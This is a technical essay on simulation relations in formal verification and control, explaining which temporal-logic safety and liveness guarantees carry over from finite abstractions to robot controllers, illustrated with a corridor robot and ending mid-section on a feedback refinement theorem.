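# Simulation Relations and the Transfer of Safety Guarantees to Unseen Tasks

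## Tasks, abstractions and what a guarantee says

A simulation relation pairs the states of two systems so that every move of the first has a matching move of the second, and the states they reach are also paired. Computer scientists and control engineers use these relations to prove a property of a simple system and transfer it to a more complicated one. The complicated system is called the *concrete system*, and is usually a machine such as a vehicle or a robot arm whose position and speed vary continuously. The simple system is called the *abstraction*, and is usually a finite set of states with transitions between them.

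A robot with a learned controller will encounter goals and floor plans that were not in its training, and its designers want to know beforehand that it will not hit anything. Tests on sample tasks give them evidence about other tasks, but not proof. A simulation relation seems to offer stronger assurance because it concerns only how the system moves, not what the system is meant to do. Whether the guarantee holds for a new task depends heavily on what "system", "task" and "guarantee" mean.

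### Systems, disturbances and labels

The formal starting point is the transition system. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026), in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, define one by a set X of states, a set X⁰ of initial states, a set U of inputs and a relation Δ that lists the possible next states for each state x and input u. The controller chooses u but cannot control the disturbance d, which represents gusts, slipping wheels and errors in the engineers' model. If the next state is x′ = f(x, u, d), where d can take any value in a set D, then Δ(x, u) is the set of all states that those values of d can produce.

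The running example is a robot that drives along a straight corridor ten metres long, where x is its position in metres from the left end. At each step the controller picks an input u of −1, 0 or +1 metres, the floor adds an error w of at most 0.2 metres in either direction, and the new position is x′ = x + u + w. From x = 3, the robot can end up anywhere between 3.8 and 4.2 if the input is +1, so Δ(3, +1) is the interval [3.8, 4.2]. The model does not assign probabilities to the positions in that interval.

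A *labelling* assigns to each state the set of facts that hold there. Suppose *goal* holds from 8 metres up to the right end, and *obstacle* holds everywhere outside the corridor, so that running into either end wall counts as a collision. The labelling turns the robot's path into a sequence of sets of facts, called a *trace*. A *specification* is a set of acceptable behaviours, and a system satisfies it when all its behaviours are in the set. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) uses this deliberately broad definition.

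Most authors write their specifications in linear temporal logic, which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. The logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": □ (always), ◇ (eventually), ○ (at the next step) and U (until). The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some step and φ to hold at every step before it.

| Specification | In words | Formula | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
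| Safety | Something bad never happens | □ ¬obstacle | The robot never touches an end wall |
| Reach-avoid | Get there, with no collision on the way | ¬obstacle U goal | It reaches the last two metres without touching a wall |
| Liveness (recurrence) | Something good happens again and again | □◇ goal | It keeps coming back to the last two metres |
| Liveness (persistence) | Something good eventually holds for ever | ◇□ goal | It settles in the last two metres |

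A finite recording can show that a robot broke a safety rule, but it cannot show that the robot violated a liveness requirement such as "eventually come back". Reach-avoid combines safety and liveness, and authors define reach-avoid differently. The until formula above does not require the robot to avoid obstacles after it arrives. Sun and Shoukry (2022), in *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, set a deadline of H steps and require the robot to avoid obstacles until the deadline, even after it arrives. They call the reaching requirement "liveness", although the deadline means a finite recording can show that the robot violated it.

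Practical specifications mix these types. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

### Abstract, play, carry back

Abstraction-based synthesis produces a controller and a proof that it is correct. Reissig, Weber and Rungger describe it in three steps: replace the concrete system with a finite one, solve the control problem for the finite system, and refine the resulting controller so that it works on the concrete system.

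The first step is to divide the state space into *cells*, blocks of concrete states that the abstraction treats as one state. In the corridor, cell i has width η and covers the positions from iη up to, but not including, (i + 1)η. The arrows between cells follow a rule that Reissig and colleagues state in general form. For each cell and input, we compute every position the robot could reach from anywhere in the cell, then draw an arrow to each cell that contains any of those positions.

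With η = 1 and input +1, the lowest possible next position from cell i is i + 1 − 0.2 = i + 0.8, and the highest is just under (i + 1) + 1 + 0.2 = i + 2.2. This interval overlaps cells i, i + 1 and i + 2, so the abstraction has three arrows for an input meant to move the system one cell. Input 0 leads to cells i − 1, i and i + 1, and input −1 leads to cells i − 2, i − 1 and i. For width η and input u, the interval runs from iη + u − 0.2 to (i + 1)η + u + 0.2.

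Nobody can compute the reachable set of a real vehicle exactly, so engineers use a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. The proof still holds if this adds extra arrows, but it fails if an arrow is missing, because the vehicle could then do something the proof doesn't cover.

The second step is a game on the finite model. At each turn the controller picks an input, and an imagined opponent picks any arrow that leaves the cell under that input. The opponent represents both the disturbance and the position inside the cell, which the cell's number doesn't record. The controller wins from a cell if it can meet the specification whatever the opponent does.

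Ait Si and colleagues set out the standard algorithms. The one for safety starts with all pairs of a safe cell and an input, removes each pair that has an arrow leaving the remaining cells, and repeats until a round removes nothing. The corridor with 1-metre cells has ten cells and thirty such pairs. The first round removes six, including input 0 in cell 9, because it has an arrow to cell 10, which is behind the wall. The second round removes none. Every cell keeps at least one permitted input, so the controller can keep the robot off the walls forever from any starting position.

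For reachability, the algorithm works backwards from the goal cells, repeatedly adding any cell that has an input whose arrows all end inside the set built so far. In the corridor with 1-metre cells, the set never grows beyond the goal. From cell 7, the input +1 leads to cells 7, 8 and 9, so the algorithm could add cell 7 only if it were already in the set. Yet two steps of +1 take the real robot from anywhere in cell 7 into the goal. With 0.5-metre cells, the input +1 leads from cell j only to cells j + 1, j + 2 and j + 3, and the set grows by one cell per round until it fills the corridor.

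So the method is *sound*, in that whatever it certifies is true, without being *complete*, since it can miss a controller that exists.

For more elaborate formulas, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, turn the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads labels and tracks how much of the task remains. They pair each cell with each state of the automaton and play the game on the pairs. The controller wins if it can force the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. Their implementation accepts only formulas for which the automaton they use is deterministic, which excludes some LTL formulas.

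The third step applies the winning controller to the machine. In the simplest arrangement, a *quantizer* Q maps the robot's current position x to the cell that contains it, and the robot applies an input that the abstract controller allows for that cell. In symbols, C(x) = C_d(Q(x)), where C_d is the controller from the game. Other arrangements add an *interface*, a component that turns the abstract input into a suitable concrete one.

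Why this is correct takes one line in Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*. Write S₁ and Σ₁ for the concrete system and its specification, S₂ and Σ₂ for the abstract ones, C₁ and C₂ for the two controllers, R for the relation between the states, and B(C × S) for the behaviours of S under C. Then

B(C₁ × S₁) ⊆ R⁻¹(B(C₂ × S₂)) ⊆ R⁻¹(Σ₂) ⊆ Σ₁.

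The first inclusion follows from the relation, which ensures that each behaviour of the controlled machine has a counterpart among the behaviours of the controlled abstraction. The second holds because C₂ won the game. The third requires that a cell be labelled *goal* only if the goal covers all of it, and *safe* only if no part of it touches an obstacle. *CSymPlan* (2026), which applies the method to robot arms with many joints, accordingly makes the transfer depend on two conditions, a sound abstraction and a conservative approximation of the safe and goal sets.

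Neither Σ₁ nor Σ₂ occurs in the first inclusion. This is the whole reason to hope that a relation might serve for tasks that nobody had in mind when proving it. Calbert and colleagues stress the engineering consequence that the same interface connects the machine to any abstract controller, whatever the specification.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

Sun and Shoukry write a task as a tuple of the robot's dynamics, the formula it must satisfy, the workspace with its obstacles, and the set of initial states. Each part can change without the others. In the corridor, a worn wheel that raises the error to 0.3 metres changes the dynamics. An order to patrol between the two ends changes the formula. A crate at the five-metre mark changes the workspace and its labelling. A start at x = 9 changes only the initial states.

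Applications often keep one part fixed. For example, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, assume that the dynamics are known and the same for every task, while targets and starting points vary.

A task is *unseen* if at least one part of it was unknown when the agent was trained. The literature uses this word for two situations, which differ in when the missing part becomes known.

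Sun and Shoukry train a library of neural networks with an approximate model of the robot, but without the formula, the workspace or the initial states. Their software builds a finite model and chooses the networks that will drive the robot only at runtime, when it receives the full task. The task is new to the networks, but the software uses it to construct the controller as a whole. The system of Bayat, Ozay and colleagues also does part of its work before it receives the task, by building the abstraction offline. The user then gives each new requirement in plain English, a language model translates it into a formula, the user confirms the meaning, and the software solves a new game on the existing abstraction.

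In the other situation, the controller itself is finished before the task appears. For example, a network may take the new formula as an additional input and start acting at once, or the corridor robot may run a controller that its engineers computed for an empty corridor after someone has left the crate there.

A proof can cover much more in the first situation, because solving the game checks the new task and may well show that no controller exists. In the second, nobody has solved the new game, so any guarantee has to come from elsewhere, such as a check on each action as the robot moves. Readers of papers that advertise guarantees for unseen tasks can easily miss this difference and assume that more has been proved than actually has.

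### Every disturbance, or an average over runs

Synthesis guarantees that, in the model, the controlled system satisfies the specification from every state in the winning set, under every sequence of disturbances within the stated bounds. For the corridor, this covers infinitely many starting positions and infinitely many sequences of errors without anyone having to test them. The guarantee holds only for the model. If the floor pushes the robot by 0.3 metres even once, the guarantee no longer applies. Bayat, Abate and colleagues therefore state theirs "under the assumption of sound abstraction".

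A test score, unlike a guarantee, only summarizes sampled trajectories. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for new temporal-logic tasks, defines the success rate as the share of sampled trajectories that satisfy the formula and the violation rate as the share that break it. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for five learning methods, with 100 trajectories for each of five random seeds, and compared formulas drawn from the training distribution with formulas unseen in training.

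In a navigation world with coloured zones, DeepLTL's success rate fell from 84% to 71% on the unseen formulas, and its violation rate rose from 9% to 13%. The best method, GenZ-LTL, went from 98% success to 96%, with violations steady at 1%. On a simulated robot arm, it reached 100% success on the unseen formulas, with a violation rate that rounded to 0%. On endless tasks in the zone world, such as visiting two zones for ever while avoiding others, its violation rate was 4 to 5%.

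These are good results for the strongest method, and they are enough for many purposes, but they are averages over the runs that took place. Even if 500 independent runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to formulas and layouts drawn in the same way as the test ones, and a designer learns little from it about one particular floor plan.

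A statistical guarantee lies between the two. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses sound synthesis for the control part and treats only the translation from English into logic as uncertain. Its procedure either returns a controller or abstains, and the probability of returning one that violates what the user meant is at most a chosen α. This bound requires the new request to be *exchangeable* with the calibration examples, which means roughly that the order of the requests carries no information. A sound guarantee requires a correct model of how the machine moves, but no such assumption about where tasks come from.

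Let S₁ be a concrete system, S₂ an abstraction of it, and R a relation between their states that has been proved for one task. Suppose the task then changes in its dynamics, specification, workspace, initial states or several of these. The first question about transfer is which changes leave R valid without modification, so that every controller that wins the new game on S₂ yields a controller under which S₁ meets the new specification, from every permitted initial state and under every disturbance in the model. The second is how many of the new tasks that S₁ could perform safely S₂ rejects.

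## What a simulation relation preserves and what it does not

A robot running a fixed program leaves no inputs to choose. Its next position depends only on its current position and the disturbance, so a simulation relation has only one kind of move to match. In this simplest case, we can say exactly which properties carry over from the abstraction to the robot. The limits on what carries over mostly remain when there is also a controller.

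### Simulation, bisimulation and traces

The idea came from programming. In a handwritten memo of 1970, reproduced in the blog post *where simulation came from* (2025), Robin Milner observed that programmers often store data in an unnatural form for speed but still think about it in its natural form. His example is a program that replaces a character in a string, so that "foo" becomes "fbarbar" when "bar" replaces "o". The real program manipulates arrays of characters, while the ideal program, which nobody wrote, works on lists. Milner paired the states of the two programs so that the correctness of the ideal one implies the correctness of the real one. He published the definition in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971). He said that the real program simulates the ideal one, but later authors reversed the wording and say that the abstraction simulates the concrete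 system.

Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, gives the modern definition. A relation R between the states of a concrete system S₁ and an abstraction S₂ is a *simulation* if:

1. every initial state of S₁ has a partner among the initial states of S₂;
2. partners have the same labels;
3. whenever x and y are partners and S₁ can move from x to x′, S₂ can move from y to some partner of x′.

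R is a *bisimulation* if the first and third conditions also hold with the two systems swapped. *Trace inclusion* requires no relation on states, only that every trace of S₁ is also a trace of S₂.

Suppose the corridor robot's program drives forward with input +1 until the robot is in the last two metres, then locks the wheels. Each position is the partner of the one-metre cell that contains it. The abstraction has arrows from cell 3 to cells 3, 4 and 5. A robot anywhere in cell 3 ends up in one of these, so the third condition holds for cell 3. It also holds for the other cells. But the relation is not a bisimulation, because a robot at exactly 3 metres lands between 3.8 and 4.2 metres and cannot match the arrow to cell 5.

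The standard example that distinguishes these notions is a pair of small systems, a(b + c) and ab + ac. Here a means "drive to the junction", b means "turn left", c means "turn right" and + is a choice, and each robot stays where it ends up. The first robot chooses its turn at the junction, while the second chooses when it sets off. Both have the same two traces, one turning left and one turning right, so trace inclusion holds in both directions. The first system simulates the second, because a robot that can make either turn at the junction can match one that can make only one of them. The second doesn't simulate the first, because after a it can make only one of the two turns, whichever branch it took.

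Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. For example, a(b + c) + ab and a(b + c) simulate each other, but only the first can perform a and reach a state where b is possible and c is not.

So a simulation is sufficient but not necessary for trace inclusion. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, also cover backward simulations, which match a run from its end to its beginning. These handle the case above, since the end of the run shows which branch the second robot should have taken. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* that a complete method for trace inclusion in general needs both directions. Forward simulations are attractive because the checks are local. An engineer lists the pairs and compares the immediate moves of each, without following a whole run.

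### The preservation theorem

Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be any run of S₁. By the first condition, S₂ has an initial state y₀ that is a partner of x₀. By the third, S₂ can move from y₀ to some partner y₁ of x₁, then to a partner y₂ of x₂, and so on for as long as the run lasts. By the second, the two runs have the same trace. If every trace of S₂ satisfies a formula φ, then so does this one, and since the run was arbitrary, S₁ satisfies φ.

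The construction of the second run does not use φ, so one relation works for every linear-time formula that mentions only labels on which partners agree. For the parked robot, the same relation covers both "never touch a wall" and "settle in the last two metres".

Linear temporal logic describes runs one at a time. *Branching-time* logic can also describe the choices that remain open along the way. Its most general common form, CTL*, adds two quantifiers, A ("on every run from here") and E ("on some run from here"). The *universal fragment*, ACTL*, allows only A and applies "not" only to single labels. In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) proved that every ACTL* formula that holds in the abstraction also holds in the system. The proof is by induction on the formula, and the step for A uses the argument just given. Each run from x has a counterpart from y,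 so what holds on every run from y holds on every run from x.

Every LTL formula becomes an ACTL* formula when a single A is placed in front of it, but ACTL* can also express properties that LTL cannot. The formula A○(A○b ∨ A○c) means that after the first move the robot has committed to one of the turns. It is true of ab + ac and false of a(b + c), although the two have the same traces. So trace inclusion does not preserve ACTL*, but simulation does. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth note in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two systems satisfy the same ACTL* formulas exactly when each simulates the other.

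Bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same CTL* formulas, but Clarke and colleagues report that abstractions this exact generally allow very little simplification. They derived one-directional abstractions from the program text, without building the full state space, and used them to verify a pipelined arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

### Goals that only the abstraction can reach

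Whether a property is a safety or a liveness property is independent of whether it must hold on every run or only on some run. *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022), a set of lecture slides, arranges the four combinations in a grid, with A□p and A◇p as the universal properties and E□p and E◇p as the existential ones. Simulation preserves the universal properties but not the existential ones.

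Suppose a ridge that the robot cannot cross runs across the corridor at 7.5 metres, and the robot can take any of the three inputs at each step. If it starts at 3 metres, it never reaches the goal at 8. But cell 7 contains floor on both sides of the ridge. The abstraction has an arrow from cell 6 to cell 7, because a robot can enter on the near side, and an arrow from cell 7 to cell 8, because a robot on the far side can leave that way. Together, these arrows form a path to the goal that no robot can follow, so E◇goal is true of the abstraction but false of the corridor.

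Existential formulas carry over in the opposite direction, from the system to the abstraction, so if the abstraction has no path to the goal, the real corridor has none either.

Simulation does not preserve some properties that mix universal and existential path quantifiers. One example is A□E◇reset, which means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads back to the reset state. A designer may well want this kind of guarantee that a robot can always get back to its charger. Simulation does not preserve freedom from deadlock either, and Clarke and colleagues conclude that one has to prove a stronger property of the abstraction, that it makes progress. In a footnote, one of them writes that he or she prefers systems that will do something useful "to those that might", so the stronger property is what you really want anyway.

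Determining whether a robot can reach the goal when it picks its own inputs requires alternating simulation relations, which separate the controller's choices from the disturbance. Calbert and colleagues trace these relations back to 1998 work by Alur and others.

### Loops, standstills and idle steps

The theorem covers universal liveness properties, but the abstraction can fail one that the real system satisfies. The parked robot advances at least 0.8 metres per step until it reaches the goal, so ten steps are always enough. With one-metre cells, the proof still fails for the same reason as in the reachability game. The abstraction has a run that stays in cell 3 forever, so it does not satisfy A◇goal. Half-metre cells again remove the loops.

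A deadlock is worse, because it can make a false guarantee look proved. If the battery dies at 3 metres and the model gives that state no further moves, the third condition holds trivially there. An abstraction with half-metre cells still satisfies A◇goal, even though the robot is stuck in the corridor. Whether this counts as a violation depends on the semantics, because if only infinite runs matter, a robot with no infinite runs satisfies every universal formula. Grumberg avoids this problem by requiring every state to have at least one successor. The state at 3 metres then gets a move to itself, and the abstraction needs a matching loop, so it no longer satisfies A◇goal.

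Properties can also hold vacuously without a deadlock. "Every request eventually gets a grant" is true of a system in which nobody ever makes a request. Grumberg suggests E◇request as a sanity check, but that formula is existential, so it can hold in the abstraction and still fail in the system.

Clarke and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. They checked its output modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. The product of these moduli, 110,880, is larger than the number of possible 16-bit outputs, so the five remainders determine the output. Their formula required that when the circuit finishes, either the output is right or the overflow flag is on, so a circuit that always raises the flag would satisfy it. To rule this out, they used a second abstraction that keeps only the number of bits in each factor, and proved that the flag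 stays off whenever the two lengths add up to at most 16. This second formula is universal, so it carries over from the abstraction to the circuit, which makes it a better check than an existential one.

A looser definition of simulation can also fail to preserve liveness. Programmers often compare systems in which one visible action takes many internal steps, and let the abstraction do nothing when the concrete system takes an internal step. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) covers five such relations, all of which preserve safety but must be extended to preserve liveness.

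Derrick and colleagues show why a forward simulation may not preserve progress. Their abstract object adds a number to a shared variable and returns the old value in a single step. The implementation reads the variable, tries to store the new value, and starts again if the store fails. In the version they consider, a store fails even if another thread has only read the variable in the meantime, so a scheduler that alternates the reads of two threads can keep both looping forever. There is still a forward simulation, because the abstract object can match each failed attempt by taking no step. To rule out such loops, they add an order on the concrete states with no infinite descending chains and require every concrete step without a matching abstract step to decrease in that order. Only finitely many of these steps can then occur in a row. Grumberg's definition doesn't need this condition because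 it matches every step with exactly one step.

### Secrets and subsets of traces

A simulation relation may not preserve requirements that depend on more than one run, such as secrecy. For example, a patrol robot may take either the left or the right corridor regardless of whether the vault is full, so an onlooker learns nothing about the vault from its route. An engineer then changes the program so that the robot goes left exactly when the vault is full. The old robot simulates the new one, and every trace of the new robot was already a trace of the old one, but the onlooker can now tell from the route whether the vault is full.

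*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general account. An ordinary specification is a set of acceptable traces, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces and can therefore relate one run to another. Trace inclusion means that the concrete system's traces are a subset of the abstraction's, so the hyperproperties it preserves are those closed under subsets, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of traces is also acceptable.

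Removing runs from a system can break one definition of secrecy but not another. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second, so removing that third run can break the property. *Observational determinism* requires that any two runs that start out looking alike to a public user continue to look alike. Removing runs cannot break this property, because it only constrains the pairs that exist. The problem also arises outside secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider consider a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs, which a refinement that keeps only the slow runs would exceed.

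One way around this is to require more of the abstraction. In *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, Attiya and Enea (2019) consider a refinement in which each scheduler that resolves the implementation's choices has a matching scheduler of the abstraction that produces the same set of visible traces. Any hyperproperty that the abstraction satisfies under every scheduler then carries over to the implementation. The free patrol robot already fails this stricter test, because one possible scheduler sends it left exactly when the vault is full. Attiya and Enea took forward simulation to be enough for their refinement. The two looping threads are a counterexample, and Derrick and colleagues proved that forward simulation with the added order is enough.

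### Probabilities and the time between samples

The transitions in an abstraction have no probabilities attached. For example, a robot's error might be anything up to 0.2 metres on each of two floors, but reach 0.2 metres once in a million steps on one floor and every second step on the other. The same abstraction simulates the robot on both floors because the possible moves are the same. If the abstraction has no path to a collision, the probability of a collision is zero on either floor, but if it has such a path, the simulation relation doesn't show whether collisions are common or rare.

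A liveness property can be false because of a single run that has probability zero. For example, a robot whose wheels spin in place at random on half of its steps reaches the goal with probability 1, but A◇goal is false because the wheels spin forever on one run. Probabilistic relations can preserve such probabilities, but they require more than matching transitions.

Finally, these guarantees cover only discrete steps, and real robots move between them. Suppose a step takes one second and a crate stands in the corridor from 5 to 5.5 metres. A robot at 4.8 metres that drives forward is somewhere between 5.6 and 6 metres one second later. Neither sampled position lies inside the crate, so the trace does not contain the obstacle label, although the robot has driven into the crate. Neither a finer abstraction nor a bisimulation would help, because the labels describe the robot only at the sampling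 instants.

Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems*, restore some of the lost information. They divide time into intervals of length τ and record, for each label, one of four patterns: it holds throughout the interval, only at the start, only at the end, or not at all. They then translate the LTL formula into an automaton that reads these patterns instead of instantaneous labels. Their example is a surveillance drone that flies at about 4 metres per second over an area 33 metres square, with τ set to one second. Checking that it always stays out of a red zone took 1.3 seconds, and checking the most complicated formulas took about 90 seconds.

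None of the four patterns fits a label that changes and changes back within one interval, as happens at the crate. Pruekprasert and Eberhart rule this out by assuming that no trajectory crosses the border of the same region twice within τ. Their method is sound for continuous time under that assumption, but it does not detect when the assumption is violated. In the drone example, the red zone is 4.2 metres wide and the drone covers at most 4.1 metres in a second, so it can't fly straight across between two samples. Pruekprasert and Eberhart mention that further patterns could relax the assumption, but that it is unclear how to keep the translation sound with them.

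In an unseen task, a new floor plan with one thin obstacle can break this condition without changing the dynamics or the relation proved from them. A cruder remedy is to enlarge the obstacles. If the corridor robot travels at most 1.2 metres per step, every point on its path is within 0.6 metres of one of the two samples, so keeping the samples more than 0.6 metres from the crate is enough, though this makes more than a metre of floor unusable.

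In the table, "yes" means a property proved for the abstraction also holds for the concrete system. The whole table assumes that every state has at least one move. In every column but the last, each step is matched by exactly one step.

| Property | Trace inclusion | Simulation | Simulation in both directions | Bisimulation | Forward simulation with unmatched steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on every run (□ ¬obstacle) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
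| Liveness on every run (◇ goal) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Universal branching-time (ACTL*) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some run reaches the goal (E◇ goal) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed branching-time (A□E◇ reset) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperproperties closed under subsets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety ones only |
| Other hyperproperties (generalized noninterference) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
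| Probabilities of events | No | No | No | No | No |
| Behaviour between samples | No | No | No | No | No |

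## Relations strong enough to carry a controller

Once the robot has inputs to choose from, a guarantee means that some way of choosing them makes the robot meet the specification whatever errors the floor adds. The controller chooses the input, and the environment determines the outcome. Plain simulation treats these as a single move, so it can hold between two systems when a controller doesn't transfer from one to the other, and fail to hold when a controller does.

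If S₂ simulates S₁, the abstraction has an arrow for every move of the robot, but it may also have paths that no robot can follow, like the one across the ridge at 7.5 metres. A controller free to choose any arrow would plan a route over the ridge. If instead S₁ simulates S₂, every arrow matches something the robot can do, though perhaps only by luck. Suppose a charging plate covers the floor from 4.1 to 4.2 metres. A robot at 3 metres that applies +1 lands somewhere between 3.8 and 4.2, so the abstraction can include an arrow to the plate and S₁ still simulates S₂. But whether the robot lands on the plate depends on the error, which the controller cannot control.

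### Alternating simulation

The remedy is to match inputs in one direction and outcomes in the other. *Alternating Refinement Relations* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 1998) introduced this idea for systems of several components, where each transition is a move in a game between the components.

Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the transition relations of the concrete system and the abstraction. An input is *available* in a state if it leads to at least one next state. A relation R is an *alternating simulation relation* from S₁ to S₂ if

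∀(x, y) ∈ R, ∀v available in y, ∃u available in x, ∀x′ ∈ Δ₁(x, u), ∃y′ ∈ Δ₂(y, v): (x′, y′) ∈ R.

The formula describes one round of a game. The abstract controller chooses v, and the interface responds with a concrete input u, which may depend on x, y and v. The environment then chooses an outcome x′, and the interface chooses an abstract state y′ that the abstraction allows as a successor and that is a partner of x′. R qualifies if the interface can always find such a u and y′.

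The order of the quantifiers matters because the interface has to select u before the error occurs. If u could depend on the error, a robot with finely adjustable inputs could cancel every error and stay at a single point forever, which no real controller can achieve.

Plain simulation is a special case. If every state has only one available input, as for the parked robot, the formula requires S₂ to simulate S₁. If every input has only one outcome, it requires S₁ to simulate S₂.

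Alur and colleagues showed that an algorithm can check alternating simulation, like ordinary simulation, in polynomial time. The corresponding version of trace inclusion takes at least exponential time to check in the worst case. They also characterized the relation in ATL, a temporal logic whose formulas describe what a group of players can enforce. So if the controller can force the abstraction to reach the goal, it can force the robot to reach it too, although the existence of some run that reaches the goal does not carry over.

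### What the robot has to carry on board

An alternating simulation relation ensures that every abstract controller has a concrete counterpart, but the counterpart may be unwieldy. In the general construction, the concrete controller stores the current abstract state y. At each step, the abstract controller picks an abstract input v, the interface turns v into a concrete input u, and the robot moves to x′. The interface then searches the successors of y under v for one related to x′ and stores it for the next step.

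Reissig and colleagues raised two objections to this construction. One is that it needs the exact state x, while many sensors and digital controllers supply only a cell. They show that the exact state can be necessary with an example of a plant in which two states share one partner. In one state, input 1 moves the plant on and input 0 leaves it where it is, and in the other the effects are reversed. The relation is a valid alternating simulation, because an interface that reads the exact state can pick the input that works. A controller that reads only the shared partner has to treat both states the same way, so from one of them the plant can stay put when the abstraction must move.

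The other objection is that the concrete controller may contain the entire abstraction, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. The example works like a patrol between two end stations with one room in the middle. The abstraction has two states for the middle room, one for each direction of travel, so an abstract controller can move right in one and left in the other without any memory. The real plant has only one middle room, and the correct input there depends on where the plant came from. Its controller therefore needs memory, even though it uses the same inputs as the abstract controller.

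Reissig and colleagues note that the relations in both examples also satisfy the stricter definitions of approximate bisimulation, so choosing a relation that meets those definitions prevents neither problem.

### Feedback refinement relations

Their solution is to demand more of the relation. R is a *feedback refinement relation* from S₁ to S₂ if every concrete state has at least one partner and, for every pair (x, y) in R:

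1. every input available in y is also available in x;
2. for every such input u and every x′ in Δ₁(x, u), all partners of x′ are in Δ₂(y, u).

This is stricter than alternating simulation in two ways. The robot must apply the abstract input unchanged, and every partner of x′ must be a successor of y, whereas alternating simulation requires only one to be. The controller can therefore use whichever partner the quantizer reports, without keeping any history.

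The availability condition also covers the dead battery from the previous section. If a robot at exactly 3 metres cannot move, no input is available there, so the condition allows no input in the cell that contains that point. An abstract controller that has to reach the goal must keep the robot out of the whole cell.

The requirement on all partners matters when a state has more than one, as happens with imperfect sensors. If a robot is at 3.98 metres and its sensor is off by up to 5 centimetres, it may report cell 3 or cell 4. An arrow into only one of these cells would not account for the other report.

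The first section's rule for drawing arrows produces a feedback refinement relation when it is applied to cells. Sundarsingh, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the rule to each robot in a team. They also make an input unavailable in a cell if it could take the robot off the grid.

Reissig and colleagues proved, under a mild technical condition, that if a control problem can be solved using some abstraction with a feedback refinement relation, it can also be solved using one whose states are sets of concrete states. More exotic abstract states would therefore not make more problems solvable. The relations also compose: if S₂ abstracts S₁ and S₃ abstracts S₂, then S₃ abstracts S₁. An engineer can therefore build a coarse model from a finer one without going back to the physical model.

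### Memoryless concretization relations

The drawback of feedback refinement is that the robot has to apply the same input everywhere in a cell. Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless concretization relation*, give an example where this makes the abstract game impossible to win. A point moves along a segment from −L to L according to x′ = x + u, and has to reach 0 exactly. The three cells are the negative numbers, 0 and the positive numbers. Any constant input takes at most one negative position to 0, so the abstract game has no winning controller, even though u = −x takes every position to 0 in one step.

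More precise computation does not always remove the difficulty. Calbert (2024), in *Abstraction Relations over Dynamical Systems*, points out that where neighbouring trajectories drift apart, a constant input spreads a cell over many others even with a tight estimate of the reachable set. An input that varies with position inside the cell can pull the trajectories back together.

A *memoryless concretization relation* permits such inputs. It requires that

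For every pair of states (x, y) in R and every input v available in y, there is an input u available in x such that, for every successor x′ in Δ₁(x, u), every state y′ with (x′, y′) in R belongs to Δ₂(y, v).

The interface may again choose u from the exact state x, as in alternating simulation. But every abstract state related to x′ must be a successor of y, as in feedback refinement, so the controller needs no memory of earlier abstract states.

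Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues show by example that a controller can fail without that last requirement. A system must get from state 1 to state 5 without entering state 3, an obstacle. From state 1 it moves to state 2, where input 0 leads to the target and input 1 to the obstacle. State 2 has two partners in the abstraction, b and c, but the abstraction has a transition only to b. The abstract controller applies an input α, which the interface translates as 0 in b and as 1 in c. This controller succeeds in the abstraction because the run never enters c. In state 2, however, a concrete controller without memory may pick either partner, and if it picks c, it applies input 1 and steers the system into the obstacle.

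Adding the missing arrow to c restores the guarantee, and any alternating simulation can be extended in this way. But the extra arrows give the opponent more options. In the example, they reduce the number of solutions to the abstract game from two to one, and in other cases none may remain. Calbert and colleagues illustrate the effect with overlapping round cells in two dimensions. For one cell and input, alternating simulation needs four successors, just enough to cover the reachable set. The memoryless relation needs fifteen, because it must include every cell that touches the set.

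If the cells do not overlap, each state has exactly one partner, so "some partner" and "all partners" mean the same thing. Alternating simulation and memoryless concretization then coincide, and the memory problem disappears. This is true of the corridor, although its controller may still need the exact position.

### One relation, every specification

Reissig and colleagues proved two theorems that matter for transfer. The first gives a sufficient condition. Let R be a feedback refinement relation, Σ₁ a specification for the robot, and Σ₂ an abstract specification strict enough that any robot run related by R to a run in Σ₂ belongs to Σ₁. If the controller C satisfies Σ₂ on the abstraction, then C connected to the robot through a quantizer satisfies Σ₁.

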